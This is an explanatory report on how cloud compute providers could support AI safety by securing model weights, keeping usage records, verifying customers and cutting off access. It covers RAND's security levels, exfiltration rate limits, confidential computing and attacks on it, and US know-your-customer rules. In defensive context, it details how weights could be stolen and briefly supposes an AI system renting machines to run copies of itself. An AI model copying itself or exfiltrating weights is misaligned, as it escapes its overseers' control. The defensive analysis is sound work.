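# What compute providers can do for AI safety: securing model weights, checking what is being trained, and cutting off access

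## Who compute providers are and why they are asked to help

A compute provider is a firm that owns or operates data centres and supplies their computing power to AI developers. The largest, known as hyperscalers, include Amazon Web Services, Microsoft Azure and Google Cloud. Most providers rent machines to outside customers, but the term also covers companies such as Meta that run very large data centres mainly for their own use. The most capable AI models need tens of thousands of specialised chips, so nearly every developer of such models either depends on one of these firms or belongs to one.

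Governments that want AI developers to follow safety rules have relied heavily on what the developers report. Researchers and officials have therefore turned to compute providers as a second source of information and a point of control. Providers already guard the data centers and bill the customers, and they can switch the machines off. Researchers' and officials' proposals would have providers use these powers for safety as well as for business.

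### The machines and the supply chain

AI models run on accelerators, chips that carry out many simple calculations in parallel. Nvidia's graphics processors (GPUs) are the best known, while Google and Amazon design their own, the TPU and Trainium. A server holds several accelerators, and fast network links join servers into a cluster so that thousands of chips can work on a single job. A data centre houses one or more clusters and provides their power supply, cooling and outside connections. Engineers call any job that runs on this equipment a workload.

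Training and inference are the two workloads that matter most here. In training, software passes large amounts of data through a model and adjusts the model's internal numbers, called weights, until its outputs improve. Anyone who has the file of weights can run the model. Inference means running a trained model to produce outputs, such as an answer to a user's question. The balance between the two varies by company. OpenAI divided its 2025 compute about evenly between inference and research and development, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, spent less than a third of its $8.9 billion compute bill for the first half of 2026 on serving customers and most of the rest on training, research and internal use, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*.

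Researchers measure the size of a training run in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single calculations such as multiplying two numbers. AlphaFold 2, a model that predicts the shapes of proteins, took fewer than 10^23 FLOP to train, and GPT-4 took on the order of a hundred times more. FLOP/s measures speed, as the number of operations a chip or cluster performs each second.

An accelerator changes hands several times before a developer can use it. A company such as Nvidia or AMD designs the chip, and a contract manufacturer such as TSMC in Taiwan fabricates it. The chip then often goes to a server vendor, which builds it into a complete computer. The compute provider buys these servers in bulk, installs them, and sells access over a network, sometimes by the second and sometimes under multi-year contracts. The AI developer sends code and data to machines that its staff may never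 see. Google fills several of these roles, since it designs its own accelerators, runs them in its data centres, and uses them for its AI laboratory as well as for paying customers.

### Why compute is a practical point of control

*To Govern AI, We Must Govern Compute* (Heim, Anderljung and Belfield, 2024) gives four reasons to govern AI through hardware rather than through data or algorithms. Large-scale AI development is detectable, because it needs thousands of chips in one place and a great deal of electricity. Compute is excludable, because chips are physical objects that their owner can withhold from a particular user, whereas anyone with a copy of a dataset or an algorithm can share it. Compute is also quantifiable, in chips, hours and operations per second. Finally, few firms can make the chips or the machines that produce them, so rules for a handful of companies cover most of the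 supply.

The first of these has grown stronger as data centres have become larger and so harder to build unobserved. OpenAI's data centres had 1.9 gigawatts of capacity at the end of 2025, which Epoch AI compares to the power needs of about 1.5 million American homes.

The same three authors describe where the approach fails. Better algorithms and chips steadily reduce the hardware needed to reach any given level of capability, so a model that only a giant cluster can train today may later need a modest one. They respond that a few heavy users of compute will still produce the most capable models of the day for as long as scale brings an advantage. That response doesn't cover small specialised models with dangerous uses, and a limit low enough to catch something the size of AlphaFold 2 would also catch many harmless projects. They also warn that close monitoring can leak commercial and personal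 information, and that control over compute gives governments and companies a power they may abuse. For these reasons they want any such regime to exclude small-scale computing.

### Who owns frontier compute and who rents it

A few companies own most of the world's AI compute, and their share has grown. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI hardware, estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of it in the last quarter of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Google had the largest share, about a quarter of the total, and Epoch AI attributes its lead to its TPUs. The estimates are based on company disclosures and analysts' figures, and do not cover every chip.

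The developers of the leading models make up a different list. To compare them, Epoch AI converts every chip into "H100-equivalents", using the peak speed of Nvidia's H100 as the unit. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* gives the example of Google's TPUv7, which performs about 2.3 times as many operations per second as an H100, so a million of them count as 2.3 million H100-equivalents. The table gives the estimates for the end of 2025 and the usual source of each developer's machines at that time.

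| Developer | Compute in use, December 2025 (H100-equivalents, median) | 90% interval | Source of the machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 | Rents, mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 | Parent company owns them |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 | Rents, mainly from Amazon and Google |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 | Parent company owns most and rents some |
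| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 | Owns most |

The ranges for Google DeepMind and Meta are wide because neither parent company discloses how it divides its chips between its AI laboratory and its other business. Meta, for example, also needs accelerators to choose which posts and advertisements its users see. The five developers together probably used less than half of the world's AI compute, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). A provider looking for frontier training would therefore have to distinguish it from a larger amount of other AI work.

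During 2026 the distinction between renting and owning compute became less clear. OpenAI still rents. *TensorWave OpenAI deal* (Dina, 2026) reported that it is taking 457 megawatts of AMD-based capacity from TensorWave, a smaller provider, under a six-year deal. It has also leased a whole 10-gigawatt campus, according to *OpenAI leases 10-gigawatt AI data center campus from SoftBank’s SB Energy* (Deutscher, 2026). By November the company was making public commitments about campuses that it will "own and operate", in the words of a press release quoted in *OpenAI rebrands data centers as ‘compute campuses,’ unveils new framework* (Shapero).

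Anthropic buys computing capacity from an even wider range of providers. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic is racing to obtain the AI boom's most vital resource*, the prospectus for its share offering lists commitments of $121.3 billion to Google, $120.5 billion to SpaceX, $110 billion to Amazon and $44.9 billion to Microsoft. Fluidstack and Lambda, two newer firms that specialise in AI capacity, have deals worth $50 billion and $41.3 billion respectively. Anthropic now also buys some chips directly from Nvidia, AMD and Broadcom, and will consider sites as small as 50 megawatts.

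It has also begun a programme called Anthropic Direct, in which partners supply the land, the electricity and the day-to-day operation of a data centre while Anthropic leases the capacity. The purpose, according to UA.News' *Anthropic commits to spend up to $567 billion on computing capacity*, is to depend less on suppliers that also compete with it. (The Indian Express puts the company's total commitments, chip purchases included, at $895.4 billion.)

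SpaceX is both a developer of frontier models and a compute provider to a rival. After it absorbed xAI, it agreed to rent Anthropic the whole of the Colossus 1 data centre in Memphis, which has the computing capacity of about 300,000 H100s.

Using compute providers as a check on AI developers would require the cooperation of a small but growing number of firms, and some of the newcomers were mining cryptocurrency a few years ago. A developer that runs its own site has no outside provider to check it. Even when the provider is a separate company, it may have a stake in the developer, which gives it a conflict of interest. In 2023, for example, Amazon and Google agreed to invest a combined $6 billion in Anthropic.

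Hyperscalers also run finished OpenAI and Anthropic models on their own machines and sell access to them. The developer may have no operational control over that computing capacity, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*. In these cases, the provider handles the model much more directly than if it only rented out the machines.

### Four roles

*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, March 2024) gave the fullest early account of what providers might do, proposing four roles for them.

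As a **securer**, the provider protects model weights, code and data from theft and keeps the infrastructure running. It is responsible for locks, guards, firmware, firewalls and keeping customers separate from one another. The customer is still responsible for its own accounts, staff and access permissions, and weak security there can undermine the provider's protections.

As a **record keeper**, a compute provider stores high-level facts about who used its machines, how many they used and for how long. These records show governments where AI development is heading and tie compute use to a real company. After an accident, they help investigators work out who trained or ran the system.

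As a **verifier**, a compute provider checks that customers are who they claim to be, that a workload is of the declared type, and that the amount of compute used matches what the developer reported.

As an **enforcer**, a compute provider refuses, slows, reduces or ends access when a customer breaks a rule set by law or by the provider's terms of service.

Record keeping and verification are easy to confuse. Suppose a developer claims that it spent three months training several small models, none large enough to trigger a legal duty. The provider's billing system already records the chips and hours the developer used. If an employee compares that record with the developer's claim and asks about the differences, the provider is verifying. Heim and colleagues treat reporting to a government separately from all four roles. In many cases they would have the provider hand over its data only under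 an existing legal power such as a warrant, but a regulator might require the provider to report a very large training run without being asked. They also separate verification from enforcement. A provider might cut off a customer because of information from the police rather than its own checks, and a violation that the provider does find might lead to a fine instead of a cut-off.

The authors then rated how feasible each role was, based on their own judgement of what providers could do with the tools available in 2024.

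| Role | Task | Feasibility as judged in March 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Securer | Physical, infrastructure and network security | Feasible against low-end threats, in a supporting role; not sufficient against expert attackers with ample resources |
| Record keeper | Collecting and protecting usage records | Highly feasible; providers already do it |
| Verifier | Confirming a customer's identity | Likely feasible with a rigorous process, for customers who use compute at large scale |
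| Verifier | Classifying workloads | Likely feasible for large-scale pre-training (the main, most compute-heavy stage of training) and inference |
| Verifier | Accounting for compute | Feasible, by several methods, for the same large workloads |
| Verifier | Checking details of code or data | Not possible without looking at the customer's code or data; new "confidential computing" techniques could change this |
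| Enforcer | Cutting off an account | Highly feasible and already common |
| Enforcer | Cutting off a particular model | Not possible without looking at the customer's code or data; may become possible with technical effort |

The ratings are high for tasks the provider can do from outside the customer's workload, using bills, hardware measurements and control of accounts. They fall to "not possible" for tasks that depend on what is inside the workload, which providers promise not to inspect except in narrow circumstances. Providers have practised security longer than their other roles, but the paper rates it weakest against the attackers who would most want a frontier model.

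Heim and colleagues compare this to other industries in which the state makes private firms regulatory intermediaries, with a legal duty to help apply rules to their own customers. Airlines must maintain security plans, keep passenger records, check identities and refuse boarding in specified cases, duties that closely match the four roles. Banks must keep records, establish who their customers are and act to stop illicit payments. Intermediaries are useful to regulators because each deals with many customers and can identify the few who matter, in this case by how much compute they use. Far fewer companies can support frontier AI than can hold deposits, so a scheme for compute providers would have fewer firms to supervise. The comparison is weaker where the provider and the AI developer are the same company. Heim and colleagues respond that the rules must cover internal use too, so that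 a provider cannot avoid them by not counting itself as a customer.

They also present providers as a more precise way to limit access to compute than export controls on chips. A government deciding whether to block a sale has to decide in advance for every use the buyer might make of the chips, while a provider can adjust a customer's access during use.

The paper's legal setting was US Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023. The order required developers to report training runs above 10^26 operations. It also started work on rules that would require US providers to identify foreign customers and report any who trained a model of that size. It did not explain how anyone would check the developers' reports, and it gave providers no comparable task for domestic customers. Heim and colleagues proposed a scheme to fill those gaps, but described it as a conceptual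 model that needed more legal and technical work before any government could adopt it. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

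## Protecting model weights and code in the data centre

Someone who steals a frontier model's weights can run the model cheaply without paying to train it. RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) cites reported training costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Running such a model costs an estimated half a cent or less per thousand tokens, the word fragments that language models process. The developer cannot monitor a stolen copy, and whoever holds it can train away its safeguards.

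RAND counts one known case, and arguably a second, in which one of the most capable models of its day was permanently leaked. It cites the leaks of Meta's model in 2023 and Mistral's in early 2024. In both cases, the files came from people to whom the developers had given copies, not from a break-in at a data centre.

### Who secures what

Cloud companies divide security work with their customers, an arrangement they call "shared responsibility". The provider looks after the infrastructure, and the developer looks after its own accounts, staff and code.

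Neither the provider nor the developer can make up for the other's neglect. If a criminal tricks one of the developer's engineers into giving up a login that can copy the weights, the provider's guards and firewalls won't stop the copying, because it looks like authorised work. Similarly, the developer can't fix a security flaw in the provider's firmware (low-level software built into the hardware) by vetting its own staff carefully.

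How the provider and the developer divide security duties depends on the kind of service. A developer that leases a whole building takes on some duties that a provider would otherwise perform. A hyperscaler that runs a finished model and sells access to it also has to protect the weights while they are in use. Anthropic requires partners who host its models to match its own controls, according to its May 2025 report on the protections it calls ASL-3. These controls include code review by more than one person, records of access, and defences against disloyal employees.

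Heim and colleagues point out that large providers spend heavily on security, which benefits every AI company that rents from them. But one flaw can expose many customers at once. RAND's catalogue of real attacks includes ChaosDB, a flaw in a Microsoft Azure database service that could have let one customer access another's data. It also includes the 2023 case in which Chinese spies obtained a Microsoft signing key and used it to read the email of US government departments. Other cases in the catalogue are physical attacks. In 2007, masked thieves stormed a shared data centre in Chicago that robbers had raided before.

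### From training to inference

During training, the weights are spread across the memory of thousands of accelerators, normally unencrypted because the chips have to calculate with them. The developer's engineers can reach them through the training code. The provider's administrators may be able to reach them through the software that runs the host machines, and its technicians have physical access to the hardware. The training software also saves a complete copy to storage at intervals, so that a crash does not waste weeks of work. A single run therefore leaves many copies in storage, and the later ones are nearly as valuable as the finished model.

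Storage servers usually hold these copies in encrypted form, so only someone who can use the key can read them. A developer that leaves both the file and the key with the provider is trusting the provider's staff and software with everything a thief would need to read the file.

Researchers then load more copies to test the model, train it for particular tasks, or study its inner workings. RAND notes that popular software for this work gives users full access to the weights. According to *Security* (Thiergart, 2025), a talk by the co-leader of an industry task force on the subject, researchers still sometimes had copies of weights outside the data centre, on their laptops, in May 2025.

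For inference, the developer copies the weights to every cluster that answers users' requests, and these clusters can be spread across several providers and countries. The people who run them have far more access than users, who receive only the model's output. The developer has to repeat every protection at every site, because a thief can target the least protected copy.

Developers can narrow this access without stopping the work. An Anthropic employee who needs the weights must log in with a physical security key, give a reason and get a second person's approval, and the permission expires automatically. RAND suggests numerical limits for a well-protected developer: at most 100 people with restricted access to the weights, 50 with direct access inside an isolated network, and 20 who can make copies. Some of its experts thought the weights could not be secure unless the number of people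 with access fell to the low tens, while others considered such a cut unnecessary or unworkable.

### RAND's five security levels

RAND defined five security levels, each based on the attacker it should stop. Its researchers interviewed 32 experts, 14 of them senior staff at frontier AI companies, and listed 38 ways to steal weights. They asked the experts how feasible each would be for attackers of increasing strength, and used the answers to assign defences to levels. Each level includes the defences of the levels below it.

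| Level | Attacker the system should stop | Examples of measures in the data centre |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and hackers who attack at random | Encrypted storage; the ordinary guards of a commercial data centre |
| SL2 | Professionals who make a moderate effort or have no particular target | Weights only on servers; keys in a key-management system; access logs that nobody can edit |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, terrorist groups, industrial spies and disgruntled employees | Machines shared with no other customer; two locked doors or manned checkpoints on every route in; frequent searches for intruders and hidden devices |
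| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state hacking groups, which can mount more than 100 a year | Physically separate weight storage; hardware limits on outgoing data; encryption of weights in use |
| SL5 | Most of the few operations to which the most capable states give top priority | A fully isolated network; armed guards; nobody alone with the machines; meticulous inspection of every device |

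A developer can meet the physical requirements of SL1 and SL2 by renting from any standard cloud provider. SL3 rules out the usual practice of having several customers share one machine. RAND suspects that a standard cloud service cannot provide the isolated storage that SL4 requires, though a "boutique" one might. In 2024 it judged that no one could meet SL5.

The higher levels also require independent layers of defence, each of which should hold even if all the others fail. SL3 requires two, SL4 four and SL5 eight. RAND's reason is that state attackers have large stocks of "zero-days", flaws that the software's maker does not yet know about, so a defender has to assume that attackers may already have a way through any single layer.

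The levels are based on expert judgement. RAND's interviewees largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed about what would stop the strongest attackers. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the most capable states. RAND offers the levels as a yardstick and says they are not a compliance standard.

### What developers have reached

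Developers do not publish the security level they have reached. Thiergart estimated in her 2025 talk that most frontier laboratories were just finishing SL2 and moving into SL3. She thought a few might have begun on SL4 and some were much further behind. This was her impression from working with the companies.

Anthropic activated its ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025, with more than 100 new security controls and 5.2% of its staff in security or related work. The safeguards are meant to stop attackers similar to those in RAND's SL3: criminal groups, terrorists, corporate spies and untargeted state attacks. But SL3 also covers insiders in general, whereas Anthropic excluded employees who have, or can request, access to the systems that process weights, and these employees are the best placed to steal them. Anthropic also excluded states that target the company specifically. Its own assessment,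 in the 2026 revision of its safety policy, is that ASL-3 "did prove feasible".

A draft standard now exists for the highest security level, SL5. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) sets out requirements for stopping an operation by the equivalent of 1,000 experts with years of time and up to $1 billion. Security staff from AI laboratories and data-centre companies contributed. The standard is meant to enable developers to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to put it into effect within six months of deciding to.

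The draft begins with the requirements that take years to meet, most of which concern the data centre itself. The building has to follow US government rules for rooms that hold secret intelligence, with shielding against radio emissions and double-door entrances that admit one person at a time. The accelerators need security features that their makers must design in from the start. A provider that is building a data centre now is therefore deciding, perhaps without meaning to, which security levels its customers can reach there in 2029.

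Private firms may be unable to reach SL5 by themselves. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) argues that only a government can supply some of what SL5 needs, such as counterintelligence support against foreign infiltrators. It also argues that each further layer of protection costs a company more, while much of the benefit goes to the public. Thiergart and colleagues leave open whether private staff vetting can ever be good enough. But adopting the government's methods wholesale would cause other problems. In her talk, Thiergart said that official security clearances take too long for the industry, that many of its key engineers are not US citizens, and that few of them would move to a remote desert site.

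### Limits on outgoing data

A thief has to copy a very large file out of the data centre, and the defender can slow this down by limiting the connection speed. A model with 10^12 parameters (individual weights), each stored in one byte, takes up 1 terabyte, or 8 × 10^12 bits. The time needed to copy it out is the file size divided by the connection speed.

| Limit on outgoing data | Time for 1 TB to leave |
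|---|---|
| 10 Gbit/s | 800 seconds, about 13 minutes |
| 2 MB/s (16 Mbit/s) | 500,000 seconds, about 6 days |
| 1 Mbit/s | 8 million seconds, about 93 days |
| 50 GB a month (RAND's limit for an isolated network at SL5) | 20 months |
| 5% of the file's size a year (RAND's example for SL4) | 20 years |
| 400 KB an hour (RAND's example for one research server at SL3) | About 285 years |

Limiting how fast data can leave a data centre gives the security team more time to notice a theft. Copying out 1 TB of weights takes about 13 minutes at 10 Gbit/s, too fast for anyone to act on an alert, but about three months at 1 Mbit/s. The limit also works however the attacker got in. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) observes that if only 10 GB leaves a data centre, nobody can have stolen more than 10 GB.

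These times are too long, because a thief does not need the whole file. Models still perform decently with only four bits per weight, which halves the file in the example. In many designs, each request uses only part of the model, so even a quarter of the weights might be dangerous. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (2026) also cites compression as a reason for strict limits. RAND advises defenders to assume that the useful part is at most a tenth of the file's size. On that assumption, the 93 days become 9, and the 6 days become 14 hours.

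The limit must be high enough for legitimate traffic. A service that sends its users 2 MB of text a second needs a limit at least that high, and a thief who could use all of that capacity would have a 1 TB model in about 6 days. RAND's example for SL4 would allow a model of that size only about 1.6 KB a second, less than a thousandth of what this service needs. RAND's experts argued heatedly about such limits. Some considered them an excellent defence that would barely disturb normal work, and others thought them both useless and crippling. These figures suggest that who is right depends on how the model is used, because a research cluster can tolerate a tight limit much more easily than a public service can.

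Thiergart and colleagues limit the rate at which data can leave a "weight enclave", a small area that contains only the systems that must read the weights. Everything else runs outside the enclave, in a wider protected network. A limit at the outer edge of the data centre would be less effective, because it would have to be loose enough for all the site's traffic. Hardware fixes the enclave's limit, so an attacker who has taken over the software still can't raise it.

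The enclave then has to send out less. It can remove the model's intermediate reasoning from each answer, combine many results into one, or send a general plan for a weaker model to carry out. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* proposes a related design in which the strongest model only answers short questions from a weaker "gateway" model, which writes the full text for the user. Ordinary compression also helps, because text shrinks much more than weights do. If compression cut the service's text to a tenth, the limit could fall to 200 KB a second, and the 6 days would become 58 with no loss to users.

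*Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) adds the rule that every outgoing message must match an incoming request. Malicious software inside the data centre then cannot start transmitting on its own, because someone outside has to keep sending requests, and that person needs an account that investigators can trace.

The limit is harder to enforce when several sites hold the same model. If ten data centres each hold a copy and each send out 2 MB a second, a thief with access to all ten could take a different tenth from each and finish in 14 hours. Someone therefore has to add up the traffic from every site, including those run by different providers. Tight limits also hinder training across sites, which requires constant, large data transfers between them. Thiergart and colleagues propose that staff carry these transfers on encrypted physical media, but concede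 that this may make distributed training infeasible.

The provider owns the cables and switches, but the developer knows what normal traffic looks like, so they have to set the limit on outgoing traffic together. Anthropic had "preliminary" limits in place by May 2025 and described them as more experimental than its other controls. The limits were not yet low enough to make theft very difficult, but the company reported that setting them had already helped because its staff had to find out what data was leaving and why.

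None of this protects code. A model's design takes up little space, and an engineer can memorise the essentials. A later RAND report extends the five levels to "algorithmic insights", the techniques and know-how behind AI progress, and finds them far harder to contain than weights because they are scattered across code, documents, conversations and people. Thiergart gives the example of a Google engineer who took more than 500 documents about chip design. A provider can help guard against this kind of loss by keeping access records and separating customers from one another, but the developer has to do most of the work.

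### Encrypting the weights while the chips use them

Ordinary encryption protects model weights in storage and on the network, but the chip has to decrypt them to use them, and anyone who controls the host machine might then copy them from memory. A trusted execution environment (TEE) is meant to prevent this. The chip decrypts the data only inside a protected area and blocks access by the rest of the machine, including the operating system, and by the provider's administrators. The industry calls this confidential computing.

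The developer still needs to know that a distant machine really has such an area and is running the right software in it. Remote attestation supplies the evidence, in these steps:

1. The manufacturer builds a secret key into each chip and issues a certificate that lets others recognise signatures made with it.
2. As the machine starts, the chip calculates a fingerprint of each piece of firmware and software that will run in the protected area.
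3. The developer's server sends the chip a fresh random number.
4. The chip signs a report that contains the fingerprints and the random number. An old report will not pass, because it has the wrong number.
5. The developer's server checks the signature against the manufacturer's certificate, and the fingerprints against those of code that the developer has reviewed.
6. If everything matches, the server sends the key to the weights through a channel that only this protected area can read. The chip decrypts the weights inside it and begins work.

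If any check fails, the server withholds the key and the provider's machine holds a file it cannot read. (The same signed reports could help a developer prove facts about a training run, which is a separate problem.)

Attestation identifies the code but does not show that it is safe. A program that could output the weights along with the model's answers would still pass. RAND therefore sets conditions for using TEEs at SL4. The protected area must generate the encryption key itself and never release it. It may run only signed code that auditors have examined, and that code must output only the model's answers.

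In 2024 RAND's experts overwhelmingly regarded confidential computing as the best next step for protecting weights, though RAND warned that GPU versions might not be ready for production. Nvidia's data-centre GPUs have offered it since the H100, but Thiergart and colleagues still found gaps in 2026. On Nvidia's Blackwell chips, memory isolation and code checking depend on a trusted execution environment (TEE) in the host's central processor, so a failure there can also expose the accelerator. Thiergart and colleagues want accelerators that can refuse the host access on their own, and encrypted links between accelerators, because a large model runs across many chips that constantly exchange data.

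Another concern is a "composition attack", in which an intruder combines several permitted operations, each harmless alone, to get data out. A research design called Ascend-CC (2024) addresses this by having the chip verify the order of tasks as well as the tasks themselves.

The slowdown comes mostly from encrypting data moving between the central processor and the accelerator. Calculations inside the accelerator run at nearly full speed. Zhu and colleagues, who benchmarked language models on Nvidia's Hopper chips in 2024, found a slowdown of less than 7% for most typical requests and almost none for larger models. They measured only inference, so their results are little evidence about a training run on thousands of chips.

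TEEs are weakest against someone with physical access to the machine. In October 2025, researchers at Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the firm Synkhronix published an attack called TEE.fail, in which they attached a device to a server's memory and recorded the encrypted traffic. From this they recovered keys used for attestation, so an unprotected machine could pass for a protected one. Intel and AMD replied that these products are not designed to prevent physical attacks. RAND had already noted in 2024 that confidential computing on GPUs did not protect against physical attack, and Thiergart and colleagues say the same of commercial products in general.

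This limits how well a TEE can protect the weights from the provider. A TEE protects them from a remote intruder and from a curious administrator with only software access, but the provider's technicians have the physical access that such an attack requires. A developer that uses TEEs in a rented data centre therefore still depends on the provider's guards, cameras and inspections. For SL5, Thiergart and colleagues ask for accelerators that detect tampering and can erase their secrets in response. RAND would go further and keep the weights permanently inside tamper-proof devices that can run or fine-tune the model but cannot output the weights. It knew of no such device in 2024.

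### Security conditions in US chip licences

For a short time the US government tried to make data-centre security a condition of buying chips. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs export controls, opened its Validated End User programme to data centres in October 2024. An approved operator abroad could receive advanced chips without a separate licence for each shipment, as long as it met security conditions.

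The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, built on that programme and extended controls to model weights. It required a licence to export advanced chips or the weights of the most advanced closed models to any destination, with certain exceptions. Officials would consider the sensitivity of the destination, the amount of computing power or the capability of the model, and the security requirements the recipient had accepted. The rule's stated aim was to ensure that the most advanced American weights were stored abroad "only under stringent security conditions".

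The bureau wanted to allow some storage abroad because American developers may need copies near their foreign customers to serve them well. It also thought that any export carried a risk of theft, even to an approved company in an allied country with strong controls. Unlike RAND's levels or Anthropic's safeguards, which are voluntary, these conditions would have bound the data centre's operator, and an operator that refused them could have lost its supply of chips.

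A supplement to the export regulations contained the detailed requirements. Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply with most of them and until 15 January 2026 to comply with three of the supplement's paragraphs. Two days before the May deadline, the Commerce Department announced that it was rescinding the rule.

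## Finding out who the customer is

A compute provider can guard a customer's weights without knowing who the customer is. In a know-your-customer (KYC) check, the provider establishes which company is buying, confirms this with documents, and traces the people who own or control the company. Banks have had to make such checks for decades to hinder money laundering. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) sets out the first full scheme for applying them to AI computing. The scheme would cover only customers who buy very large amounts of computing, whether American or foreign.

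### How the check would work

The trigger for identifying a customer is the total number of operations the customer uses. Egan and Heim suggested an initial threshold at about the level needed to train GPT-4 or Claude 2, two leading models of 2023, which government and industry would revise regularly. The provider can calculate a customer's total from its billing records. This total overstates the operations used in any single training run because developers also run experiments. Egan and Heim estimated that a developer's total use is two to four times that of the final run.

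Contracts often state the amount of compute in advance, so the provider can finish the identity check before service begins. If a customer's use grows over time, the provider would set warnings at, for example, 50% and 80% of the threshold. If the customer reached the threshold without passing the check, the provider would cut off the customer's access.

These warnings may leave little time. Suppose the threshold is 10^25 FLOP and a customer runs 10,000 H100s at 40% of their peak speed of about 10^15 FLOP/s each. The cluster performs 4 × 10^18 FLOP/s and reaches the threshold in 29 days, so the provider has about two weeks after the first warning and six days after the second. Egan and Heim expect few customers to cross the threshold unexpectedly, because anyone who wants thousands of linked chips has to negotiate with the provider's sales staff first. They also expect most customers to be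 either far below the threshold or well above it from the start.

For the company, the provider collects proof of incorporation, the registered address, the articles of association, a tax number, and the names of directors, senior managers and board members. For key staff and owners, it collects full names and aliases, dates and places of birth, nationalities, home addresses and government identity document numbers. It then checks these details against official registries at home and abroad. The customer also describes in general terms what the computing power is for, though Egan and Heim concede that a provider will often struggle to verify this. They think requiring a real legal entity could also help stop an AI system from renting machines to run copies of itself.

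The provider has to identify the company's "beneficial owners", the people behind the legal entity. Egan and Heim take their definition from US Treasury rules, which cover anyone who owns or controls at least 25% of the company or exercises substantial control over it. If the customer belongs to a second company, the provider has to find out who owns that company. If five partners each held 20%, none would meet the ownership threshold, so the provider would have to work out who runs the business in practice.

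Shell companies, which exist mainly on paper, make this tracing harder. Egan and Heim hoped a Treasury rule would help by requiring companies registered in the United States to report their owners from January 2024. But in March 2025 the Treasury exempted companies formed in the United States, including shell companies. Egan and Heim also suggested that a government team could investigate some customers itself and make spot checks, since so few buy at this scale.

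A reseller buys computing capacity and sells it on, so a provider that has identified the reseller's owners may still not know who is using the machines. Egan and Heim propose that the provider ask about the reseller's customers "where relevant", but give no detailed procedure.

The provider would keep records of the above-threshold compute it supplied or refused, for a period that Egan and Heim leave open. It would report a customer to the government only if the customer matched an official "high-risk" profile. Their suggested warning signs include:

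- a place on a US sanctions list or on the Entity List, which names foreign organisations subject to special export restrictions
- owners, directors or board members with strong ties to a country of concern
- internet addresses in such a country, or large amounts of data going to or from it
- money from an unclear source
- a request for far more compute than the leading models of the day needed.

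Some of these signs would also apply to innocent customers. For example, a director who is currently affiliated with a research institution in a country of concern could be an ordinary academic. After the check, the provider would keep monitoring whether the customer's pattern of use matched its stated purpose.

### The Commerce Department's proposal of January 2024

The US government's plan to identify cloud customers began as a response to foreign hackers, who were renting American servers for attacks and moving to new ones before investigators could trace them. Executive Order 13984, issued in January 2021, directed the Commerce Department to make cloud companies identify their foreign customers. Executive Order 14110 extended the plan to AI training in 2023. *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024), a rule proposed by the department's Bureau of Industry and Security,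 combined the two and was open for public comment until 29 April 2024.

The proposal covered every US company that sells "infrastructure as a service", meaning processing, storage or networks on which customers can run their own software. It set no minimum size and included free trials and minor services such as proxy servers. American resellers counted as providers, but foreign subsidiaries of American companies did not.

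Each provider would have to write a customer identification program and collect every customer's name, address, email address, telephone number, source of payment and internet addresses, but would have to verify the identities only of foreign customers and foreign beneficial owners. The 25% ownership test was the same as in Egan and Heim's scheme, but the rest of the check was lighter. The department left out national identification numbers as too burdensome, and let providers choose their own methods as long as they could form a "reasonable belief" about who the customer was.

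A provider that failed to verify a customer's identity could refuse the account, or monitor it closely while trying again to verify them, and would need a rule for when to close it. It would keep its records for two years after the customer last used the account or closed it. Once a year it would certify to the department that its program was up to date, and state how often it had failed to identify a foreign customer. Changes to the company, its services or the threats it faced would require reports between certifications, according to Cleary Gottlieb's *Proposed Rulemaking by US Department of Commerce Introduces New Obligations*.

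The proposal covered resellers in much more detail than Egan and Heim had. A US provider could work only with foreign resellers that ran an equivalent identification program, and would have ten days to give the department a copy of that program on request. If evidence showed that a reseller had no working program, the provider would have to end the relationship within 30 days.

The AI part would require a provider to file a separate report with the department when it knew of a transaction that could let a foreign customer train a large model capable of aiding cyberattacks. The report would identify the customer and disclose the training run. Foreign resellers would send the same information through their US provider. A provider would count as knowing about a transaction if it was aware that one was highly probable, or if it deliberately avoided the facts. But the department postponed the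 technical definition of such a model, saying only that it might include an amount of training compute, so a provider could not have known which runs to report.

The objections began before the AI provisions existed, when the department asked for views in 2021 and received 21 responses. Some commenters predicted that skilled hackers would get past any identity check, and most expected substantial costs. Others warned that a related power, to restrict accounts linked to particular foreign countries or people, would drive business to non-American providers. The department responded by offering exemptions to providers with good security practices, although some commenters had opposed exemptions as contrary to the order's purpose.

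The 2024 text would have providers collect payment sources and internet addresses, which is more than identification rules require of banks, according to *Commerce Proposes Significant New Regulations on AI Training and IaaS Providers* by the law firm Steptoe. Steptoe also thought providers might in effect have to check all account holders, since they cannot tell who is foreign without some checking. Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, expected the proposal to raise concerns abroad about privacy, dependence on America's largest technology firms and the reach of US law.

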